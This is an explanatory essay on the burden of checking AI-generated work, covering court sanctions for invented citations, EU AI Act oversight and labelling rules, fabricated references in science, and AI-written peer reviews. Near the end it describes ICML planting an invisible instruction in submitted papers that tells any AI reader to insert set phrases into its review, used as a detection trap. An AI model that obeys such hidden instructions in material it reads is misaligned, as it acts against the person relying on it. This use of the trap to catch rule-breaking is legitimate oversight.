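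Lijo's reanalysis of the first study also looked at how long programmers spent on corrections after colleagues had reviewed their code. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes when they had been allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not. The difference could be due to chance, but measurements that stop when the first version is ready leave out this kind of extra work.

In GDPval's workflow, the reviewer is an expert who could have done the task alone. An employee who forwards the draft unread leaves the 109-minute review to the recipient, who may be less qualified. If four recipients each review the draft in full, they spend 436 minutes in total, more than the expert would have needed to write it.

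### Making the sender check

Most workers seem to think the sender should do this work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of about 990 people who answered, 64 percent mentioned reading and verifying the output before sending it, and 22 percent said senders should understand the work well enough to explain and defend it. One respondent questioned why they should read text that a colleague had forwarded without reading.

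Oxide's written guidance for its staff on language models starts from the same expectation, whereas many of the Microsoft employees were describing an unwritten rule they had seen colleagues break.

The Microsoft respondents agreed less about disclosure. About 12 percent wanted senders to say that they had used AI and how much, while 5 percent thought special disclosure unnecessary or thought it worse not to use AI. The question was open, so people who did not mention disclosure may still favour it. The experiments by Meyers and colleagues suggest why people don't disclose their use of AI. If a label makes a supervisor lose most of their trust in the sender, regardless of the work's quality, a careful employee has a reason to leave it off.

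Labelling a message as AI-generated can also make the handover worse. Fourteen respondents complained about messages that carried such a label and a request to verify them, which openly leaves the unfinished check to the recipient. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a short note that names the person accountable and states what the AI contributed, what someone has checked, and which questions remain open. For the bus report, the consultant might write, "I opened the sources for every figure in the cost table, but nobody has checked the charging schedule." The manager would then know to check the schedule first. However, a consultant who had checked nothing could still write the same note.

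Some executives have banned the practice. Tangermann reports that the head of a tech recruiting company forbade employees to use AI for internal messages after receiving too many AI-written ones. A ban is hard to enforce when employees can disguise AI text, and it rules out messages that AI would have made clearer. International Business Times UK's *Shopify Went All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online commerce company Shopify and an enthusiastic adopter of AI, also warned that unchecked AI work leaves colleagues with more to check.

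There is little evidence that any of these norms reduces the burden on recipients. Jeffrey Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, told MacLellan that teams whose members criticise one another's work and hold high standards experience less workslop, but such teams may have had more careful members to begin with. A better test would require handover notes from a random selection of teams, then compare them with the other teams on how long recipients spend checking and how many errors they miss. No such trial seems to exist yet.

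In the Microsoft answers, employees say what they want from one another, and some admit that they don't do it themselves. One wrote that everyone just dumps their work into the AI tool, then added, "I do too, because they tell me to." A rule that senders must read everything first will probably change little for that employee unless the employer also allows time for the reading.

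## The legal duty to check: court filings and EU law

Deloitte's invented court quotation came to light because a newspaper asked about it. Court filings get closer scrutiny, because a named lawyer signs each one, an opponent looks for mistakes, and a judge can punish whoever signed. In US federal courts, the lawyer's signature certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Checking whether a case exists is also quick, because its citation normally shows where to find the decision. If personal responsibility were enough to make people check what AI writes for them, it should work in court.

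### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known early failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. When Avianca asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. At a hearing in June 2023, LoDuca told Judge Kevin Castel that he had read none of the cases and had relied on Schwartz, according to Inner City Press (2023).

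After Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by them and filed copies of the supposed decisions, also written by ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel found that the two had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. Castel wrote that the opposing party "wastes time and money in exposing the deception" and that the court loses time as well. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm mistakenly listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, which they later corrected.

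### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It held 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison (2025) wrote about it in a blog post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*. Willison had hoped in 2023 that publicity about such mistakes would keep other lawyers from making them, an assumption he now called naive. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the number at 712 in late December, with about 90 percent of the decisions dating from that year. By 17 May 2026 the database listed 1,455 cases. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the entries two days later.

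| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has kept rising, but the pace seems to have levelled off at about five cases a day. This is only a rough indication, because Charlotin may add a decision long after the court issued it.

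The database counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material an AI invented, although Charlotin also includes some decisions that left the use of AI unconfirmed. One decision can cover many errors. The single entry for *Mata* records ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Invented cases that nobody notices do not appear. In some entries, the court only issued a warning. Other trackers use different criteria. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 British cases in October 2026, including suspected ones.

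Most US entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 of these and 587 involving a lawyer. In June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) described 1,058 US cases with a similar split. A judge can dismiss a self-represented person's claim or order them to pay costs, but they have no licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case. The entries involving lawyers are therefore better evidence about professional responsibility. Those entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

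A rise in the number of cases doesn't necessarily mean that sanctions don't work. The number also depends on how many people use AI to write filings and how closely others check them, not only on how careful the users are. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 200,000 two years later, while the share with an invented case falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The number of faulty briefs would rise from 100 to 400 even though lawyers had become more careful.

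eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) considers whether people have simply become better at spotting the problem, and doubts it. If they had, it asks, why has nobody found a large number of older cases? The objection is weaker than it looks. Judges and opponents read the briefs in front of them, and few have a reason to go back through a lawsuit that ended in 2023. Better detection would therefore turn up mostly new cases.

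Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) says that the 719 cases known at the time were a tiny fraction of American litigation, and that the undetected ones make the problem dangerous. Nobody knows how many there are. A court could estimate the number by looking up every citation in a random sample of its filings, and could repeat this each year to learn whether lawyers were becoming more careful.

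Repeat offenders are more direct evidence that fines don't deter everyone. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lawyer who again filed invented citations and could give the judge no valid reason for not verifying them. He had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950. This case doesn't show how many other lawyers started checking because they had read about the fines.

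The penalties are often small. By Vaquill AI's count, 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers include a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. These figures mix fines with orders to pay another party's legal fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries.

Publicity, the loss of clients and the risk of suspension probably matter more than the risk of a fine when lawyers decide whether to check a brief. Suppose that checking takes five hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill for $2,000, and that skipping the check leads to a $3,000 fine one time in ten. The expected fine is $300, so a lawyer who weighed only the fine against the lost billing would skip the check. In June 2026, a federal appeals court not only fined two lawyers $2,500 each but also suspended them from practising before it for six months.

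Several courts have tied the penalty to what the lawyer did after someone pointed out the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes before an opponent spends more time on them. It does less to make them check before filing, because a lawyer who skips the check can still hope that a prompt apology will reduce the penalty.

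### Who pays for the missing check

In June 2025 the New York lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark lawsuit by the toy company Flycatcher. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors, which included eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. Both of their clients were asking the judge to dismiss Flycatcher's claims, so MacMull was not Feldman's opponent in the lawsuit.

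Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. He then asked MacMull to check a corrected draft before Feldman filed it, which would have shifted the work of verification to a lawyer working for someone else. MacMull refused and, after several more emails, reported the errors to the judge.

At a hearing, Feldman said he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the cases and had never properly verified them. The case is therefore little help in judging how well AI programs check citations. But Failla also held that Feldman would have broken Rule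 11 even if his account were true, because the rule requires lawyers to read the cases they cite and he had not.

Feldman also kept making the same mistake. In his written response to the judge's threat of sanctions, he quoted a law firm's article about the *Mata* decision as if the words came from the decision itself. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted another brief, which cited another nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real decision, and the correct reference was on pages of Flycatcher's brief that he himself cited.

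On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. The amount of damages was still undecided. US law generally treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own, so the heaviest penalty fell on a client who had presumably paid for competent work. Some judges are uneasy about this. ComplexDiscovery reports that one judge, in a case before the District of Columbia's court of appeals, wrote that striking a brief "unfortunately penalizes the innocent client for its counsel’s offense". Failla considered lesser penalties but decided that warnings had not worked on Feldman.

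Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge who had ended a case over false AI citations later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly. The details match *Flycatcher*. Looking up 60 cases at five minutes each would have taken Feldman five hours, which at $400 an hour comes to $2,000, about a twentieth of what the lawyer had to pay.

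The award, which followed a finding of bad faith, made the person who should have done the checking pay for it, but only after the other lawyers had worked for months without knowing whether anyone would repay them. An opponent who spends an afternoon exposing one invented case, and then gets an apology, will probably not be repaid. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, Barago (2026) argues that lawyers now have to check the other side's citations as well as their own, and may need to alert the court when the other side will not correct its errors. Barago describes one court that let a defendant refile a motion without its invented cases but barred it from adding new ones in their place. This stops lawyers from relying on opponents to check their citations for free, because they cannot replace the ones their opponents expose.

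Responsibility is harder to assign when several lawyers handle the same brief. Out-of-town lawyers in US federal courts often have to work with *local counsel*, a lawyer admitted to that court. In a Pennsylvania case, *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) wrote that local lawyers swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules. But local counsel may see a brief only when it is almost due, too late to look up the cases it cites.

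In a federal case in Delaware, the court discovered that a brief cited authorities an AI had made up, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

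The result seems fair to a lawyer who had little real control over the brief and did not make excuses. But if a brief's late arrival is a good reason not to fine the last reviewer, an out-of-town firm that sends its briefs at the last minute protects its local counsel from fines while making the review worthless. That protection is limited because the local lawyer is still found to have committed a violation, which few lawyers want on their record. A local lawyer could avoid the problem by refusing to file anything that arrives less than a day before the deadline.

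A judge in a different Delaware court was stricter about lawyers delegating this check. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and attributed its unverified citations to a paralegal's review. The judge wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify citations to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. She also ordered the law firm to explain why it should not share the blame, since the errors might reflect how it trained and supervised its staff. When she wrote in July 2026, she had not yet decided whether to punish anyone.

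The attempted correction in *Leiske* was almost as bad as the original error. A day after the opponents pointed out the invented quotations, the lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the sentences. One of them still cited a 2002 decision for the claim that people who manage a company usually have a financial stake in it. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that claim. The new version had replaced a false quotation with a misrepresented source, which is harder to spot, and the opponents had to find the remaining errors themselves. The lawyer then complained that they should have discussed the matter privately before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate about false citations.

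### Florida's rule on citations

Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so courts have disagreed about whether AI calls for a new rule. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a rule on certifying AI use but chose not to adopt it. In Florida, several local courts had begun requiring people to disclose AI use and certify their citations, each in its own way. The Florida Supreme Court (2026) decided that one statewide standard would be better.

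The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Courts may punish violations. The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers people without a lawyer, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026).

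The promise covers the citations, whatever tool the signer used. This is sensible because most orders in Charlotin's database do not establish which tool produced the errors, and some of the lawyers had used legal research products. A rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use would also burden those who used it carefully and miss those who copied a wrong citation from an old brief.

However, the wording most clearly covers the errors that are easiest to catch, such as invented cases. It's less clear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case if the name, volume and page are right but the brief misdescribes what the court decided, as in *Leiske*. The representation also doesn't cover omissions, so a brief can cite every case correctly and still leave out the one that defeats its argument. Such omissions are left to other professional rules, the opponent and the judge.

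The rule probably helps most with people who represent themselves, because the sentence above their signature may be their first warning that a chatbot can invent a case. For lawyers, it mainly removes the excuse that they didn't know this, and a lawyer can still sign without reading anything, as LoDuca did.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring and the courts, but its requirements work differently from a lawyer's signature. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that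 overseers can remain aware of it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Nearly all of this concerns what overseers are able to do. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to examine a particular output before acting on it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for some police and border uses.

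Most long AI-written documents fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list includes AI that helps a judge research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer draft a brief or a consultant write a report on electric buses.

Article 50(4) applies to more ordinary writing. An organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. If the bus company put the consultant's AI-written report on its website to explain the purchase to passengers, the report would probably need a label. An unpublished report shared only between the consultant and the client would not.

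The labelling duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher who accepts responsibility for a text that nobody reviewed must therefore still label it. A company can hold the responsibility, so no individual has to sign the text as a lawyer would.

The Act doesn't define human review or set a minimum for it. An editor who opens every source has clearly reviewed the document and a manager who clicks "approve" without opening the file has not, but it is less clear whether reading only the summary, correcting the grammar or confirming that the links work would count. The word "process" suggests something more organised than a glance, and the exception would have little point if a nominal review were enough. But the alternative of "editorial control" could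 cover a newsroom whose editors supervise the output without reading every article.

The EU exemption from labelling AI-written text doesn't require the human review to catch errors. Deloitte's staff reviewed the Australian welfare report before delivery, and the government department that published it could have accepted editorial responsibility. A similar report in the EU might well not need a label, even if it contained an invented quotation. An accurate AI-written report would still need a label if nobody had reviewed it.

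Publishers have a reason to claim the exception too broadly, because disclosing AI use may reduce trust in them, as it did for the employees in Meyers's experiments. But omitting a required label can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. How strongly these fines deter publishers depends on whether a regulator can tell a real review from an invented one.

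Article 50(4) doesn't list any evidence that a publisher must keep, though one who relied on the exception would presumably have to support the claim if a regulator asked. In December 2025, the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling, which proposed that publishers record who held editorial responsibility, how they had organised the review, and when they had approved the final version. Such a record would show that someone had approved the document, but not whether the reviewer had opened any sources.

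The two articles also apply from different dates. Article 50(4), the labelling duty for published text, has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 14, the oversight duty, was due to start for most high-risk uses on the same day, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for listed uses, such as hiring and legal research by courts, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

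A regulator could test a claimed review by asking questions like those in *Leiske*. A publisher who had reviewed the report could answer them in an afternoon. In that case, Will ordered the lawyer to swear to a timeline of how he had used the AI, including who typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received, which databases they used, and whether any lawyer had checked the cited text. She also asked whether he had personally read the decisions before filing the correction.

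## Scientific papers, books and an AI-written encyclopedia

Before a journal publishes a scientific paper, the coauthors approve the text, outside experts review it and an editor makes the decision. Fabricated sources still get through. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, almost published one after using an AI tool to polish a manuscript. The tool had inserted a reference to a source that did not exist, and the journal asked about it a few weeks after he submitted the manuscript. "I felt deeply embarrassed," he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. Topaz then set out to measure how often such references are published.

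### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and his colleagues published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter, in the medical journal *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026.

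Press reports often mention a twelvefold rise in the number of fabricated references, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference grew about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how a research team decided which references were fabricated. Many references carry an identification number from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The team's software looked up the article with that number and compared its details with those in the reference. If they didn't match, and the mismatch had no harmless cause such as an abbreviated title, the software searched four databases for the cited work. The team counted the reference as fabricated if none of them contained the work, and otherwise as an error, since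 the citation merely had the wrong number.

The software was right about 91 percent of the references it called fabricated, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed, but it probably missed many. Of the 125.6 million references, it could check only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch a reference to one only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a different article's number. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) described finding more than 300 suspicious papers in a much simpler way, by searching for references whose authors included both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

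The audit also can't show who or what invented the references. Some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or shoddy manuscripts. For example, two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects.

### A much larger estimate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered four large collections in 2025. The collections are PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

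Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of references that are hallucinated without judging whether any particular one is fake. They searched for the titles of 111 million cited works and tracked the share they could not find. This share was never zero, because software misreads some titles and the databases lack some real works, but it was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treat any excess over that earlier level as hallucinated. If 1 percent of titles had always been untraceable and the share is now 1.4 percent, they would estimate that 0.4 percent of references are hallucinated.

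| Collection | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The total for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued until December.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of invented references in PubMed Central for a single month is twice the number that Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. Much of the gap probably consists of invented references without a PubMed number, which the team's *Lancet* audit skipped. But the estimate by Zhao and colleagues would also rise if real works had become harder to find since 2022, for instance because authors now cite more work that is too new for the databases. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and the larger one as a rougher guess at the true scale.

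The larger study is also better evidence that AI is the cause. Both teams found that the steepest rise began around mid-2024. Topaz's team attributed the timing to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submitted paper. This delay can't fully explain the timing, because preprints usually appear within days and hallucinated references in them rose late too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer AI tools that search the web and write the citations themselves. They also found more hallucinated references in the arXiv subfields and individual papers that showed stronger signs of AI writing.

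Paper mills also use AI, so this correlation doesn't rule them out. But most of the growth came from papers where at most a tenth of the references were untraceable. That looks more like ordinary authors accepting a few bad suggestions than wholesale fraud.

### How a false reference survives

Coauthors can easily miss a fabricated reference if each assumes that whoever added it has read the work. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of such references in papers by single authors and small teams. Additional coauthors may catch some of the errors, or larger teams may simply include more experienced people. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

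*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found at least one fabricated reference in 295 of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Only 20 of the 295 were from 2024, and the rest were from 2025. Reviewers have little time to look up references. A typical paper cited 39 works, so looking them all up at five minutes each would take more than three hours, and reviewers often have several papers to judge within a few weeks, some on unfamiliar topics. About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. If one of 39 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 13 percent chance of picking it.

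Journals did not check references reliably before AI either. CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals. Most of those errors were presumably small, but they show that nobody was routinely comparing references with their sources. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. The top tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates of such references and the bottom tenth had higher ones, but there was no consistent trend in between, so a journal's reputation helps readers less than they might expect.

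Fabricated references can spread once a paper containing them is published. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists some works only because other papers cite them. Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at a major conference in 2024. No such paper exists, but at least two real papers cite it. An author who looked up the title would find the entry and might reasonably conclude that the paper was real, so confirming that a source exists now requires opening the work itself.

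An author may copy a fabricated reference from a database in good faith, so Sakai and colleagues warn against treating one as proof that the author used AI. Copying also makes fakes harder to count. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their estimate would have left out any fake that enough authors had copied.

Doctors rely on guidelines, which rely on reviews of earlier studies. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, an announcement from a coauthor's institution, says that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. In the *Lancet* audit, the fabrication rate was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers. Doctors who read a review instead of the individual studies are therefore more likely to encounter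 a fabricated reference there than in an ordinary paper.

### Correcting the record

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit. In most cases they probably didn't know about the problem. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. Discoveries often depend on one curious reader. Retraction Watch reported on a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist.

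Experts disagree about whether journals should retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue that they should, because authors answer for everything in a paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports. Topaz agrees with Resnik and would correct, rather than retract, papers in which one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. That could cover a large share of the cases, since 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two. At the other extreme, a paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30, many of them credited to real urologists.

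Resnik's test deals with the missing support but not with what a fake reference suggests about the authors' care elsewhere, a problem that the invented citations in Deloitte's welfare report also raised. A journal could address both by asking the authors to send the relevant page of every work they cite. Authors who had read their sources could do this in a day or so. If the authors couldn't, the editor would have a much better reason to retract the paper than a single bad reference.

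Checking before publication would take less work, and software can do most of it. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 references and used software to narrow them down to 4,104 suspicious ones, which they checked by hand. But only one in ten of the papers with a suspicious reference contained a fabricated one, so a conference that rejected every paper the software flagged would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

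The organisers of ICLR, a major AI conference that received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, used software in the same way. According to ICLR (2026), the system wrongly flagged some citations of real works, such as papers whose foreign-language titles authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged submission before the organisers could reject it, and authors could appeal. Some journals are starting to make similar checks. A spokesperson for the publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with suspicious references back to their authors, and usually rejects an article if more than a small share of its references are suspicious.

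A search for missing titles can't find misrepresented sources, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than fabricated ones. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI academic search tools and found that such tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. But they still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. If authors move to these tools, fabricated references could fall sharply while many citations stay wrong.

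### Reviews that nobody wrote

The reviewers who are supposed to catch these problems use AI too. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) classified 15,899 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. More than half of all reviews showed some use of AI.

Emi's company, Pangram, sells the software that produced these figures. Pangram tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT, and found no human reviews labelled as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the software rarely accuses people who wrote every word themselves. The test doesn't show how the software labels a review when the reviewer read the paper, wrote rough notes and had an AI turn them into prose. The 21 percent is therefore a better estimate of how many reviews have AI-generated wording than of how many reviewers didn't read the paper.

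Emi thinks many reviewers let AI judge papers for them, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi argues that the scores should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to rephrase their own opinions. But reviewers who are short of time may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that they let AI judge for them.

A current AI system may well notice errors that a tired volunteer reviewer would miss. AI-written reviews do harm because they make the record wrong about who read the paper. An editor who receives three favourable reviews believes that three experts have read it, but if an AI wrote all three, the paper was reviewed in name only. If the author had already asked the same AI for comments before submitting the paper, the reviews add very little.

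ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for what it wrote. It announced these rules before the 2026 reviews began and restated them in ICLR (2025). The organisers considered detection software too unreliable to be the only grounds for punishing anyone. They ran two detectors, told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper which reviews both had flagged as fully AI-generated, and asked them to consider this when judging a review's quality. This was fair to reviewers who had used AI well, but it gave the senior reviewers more to check.

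ICML, another major AI conference, instead hid an instruction in each submitted paper to catch reviewers who used AI, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describes. The instruction, invisible to a human reader, told any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance. This exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed to review without AI. Authors had to supply a reviewer in exchange for having their paper considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers whose authors had supplied one of these people.

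The 795 reviews were only about 1 percent of ICML's total, but that doesn't contradict Pangram's 21 percent. ICML acted only against reviewers who had promised not to use AI, and its trap worked mainly on those who gave an AI the whole file and pasted in the answer. Being caught by the trap is much stronger evidence against an individual reviewer than a detector's score. ICML also punished some people who had done nothing wrong, since a rejected paper may have had several authors who knew nothing about the review.

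### arXiv's rule on survey articles

arXiv has volunteer moderators who screen submissions but do not review them in depth. Until 2025 its computer science section accepted survey articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, at the moderators' discretion. AI made both kinds very easy to write. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many of the new ones were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

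On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that such articles must first pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference. Authors must supply proof, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. Some headlines wrongly said that arXiv had stopped accepting these articles altogether.

The rule saves the moderators time by leaving verification to journals and conferences, where some reviewers now let an AI do the work. It also hurts careful authors without a publisher, whose surveys may be out of date by the time a journal accepts them. It is still a reasonable filter because publishing a survey once again takes effort, and someone who can generate fifty in a weekend is unlikely to take them all through peer review.

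Since 2026, authors who submit any kind of paper to arXiv have risked a one-year ban if it contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI's output, such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. According to Research Information, after the ban arXiv will post their papers only if a journal or conference has accepted them first. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv explained that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

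The ban is a much heavier penalty than the few thousand dollars a careless lawyer typically pays, at least for a researcher whose field expects every paper to appear on arXiv. Whether it deters people depends on how often arXiv catches violations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of hallucinated references in arXiv submissions got past moderation before the ban. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. The ban also gives authors a reason to remove obvious traces of AI, which takes far less work than checking the content.

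### Books

Nonfiction books get less outside review than scientific papers. The contract usually makes the author responsible for accuracy, and publishers seldom pay for a fact-checker. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Steven Rosenbaum's new book, *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, contained false quotations. Bove writes that more than half a dozen were invented or credited to the wrong person, apparently by the AI tools Rosenbaum had used. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called the episode "a warning about the risks of AI-assisted research and verification".

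Rosenbaum had disclosed the use of AI in the book's acknowledgements, but the disclosure didn't tell readers which quotations to doubt, and it evidently didn't lead anyone to check them all before publication. The book also had a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and endorsements from prominent journalists. Endorsers aren't expected to verify a book, but a buyer might well assume that at least one of them had.

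Self-published books may have no editor, so the first outside check comes from customers. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to find those that accused the book of being AI-written. There were 38, or 4.4 percent. The share was 35 percent in the Generative AI category, but all 13 of those accusations concerned three books. Gardening was second, at 5.7 percent.

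These figures measure suspicion, which is sometimes wrong. Two reviewers alleged AI use in books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven had no evidence and most of the others were based on generic prose, shallow content or poor writing, which people also produce without AI. In the experiments Dibia cites, most readers do little better than chance at recognising AI text, although people who use language models every day do much better.

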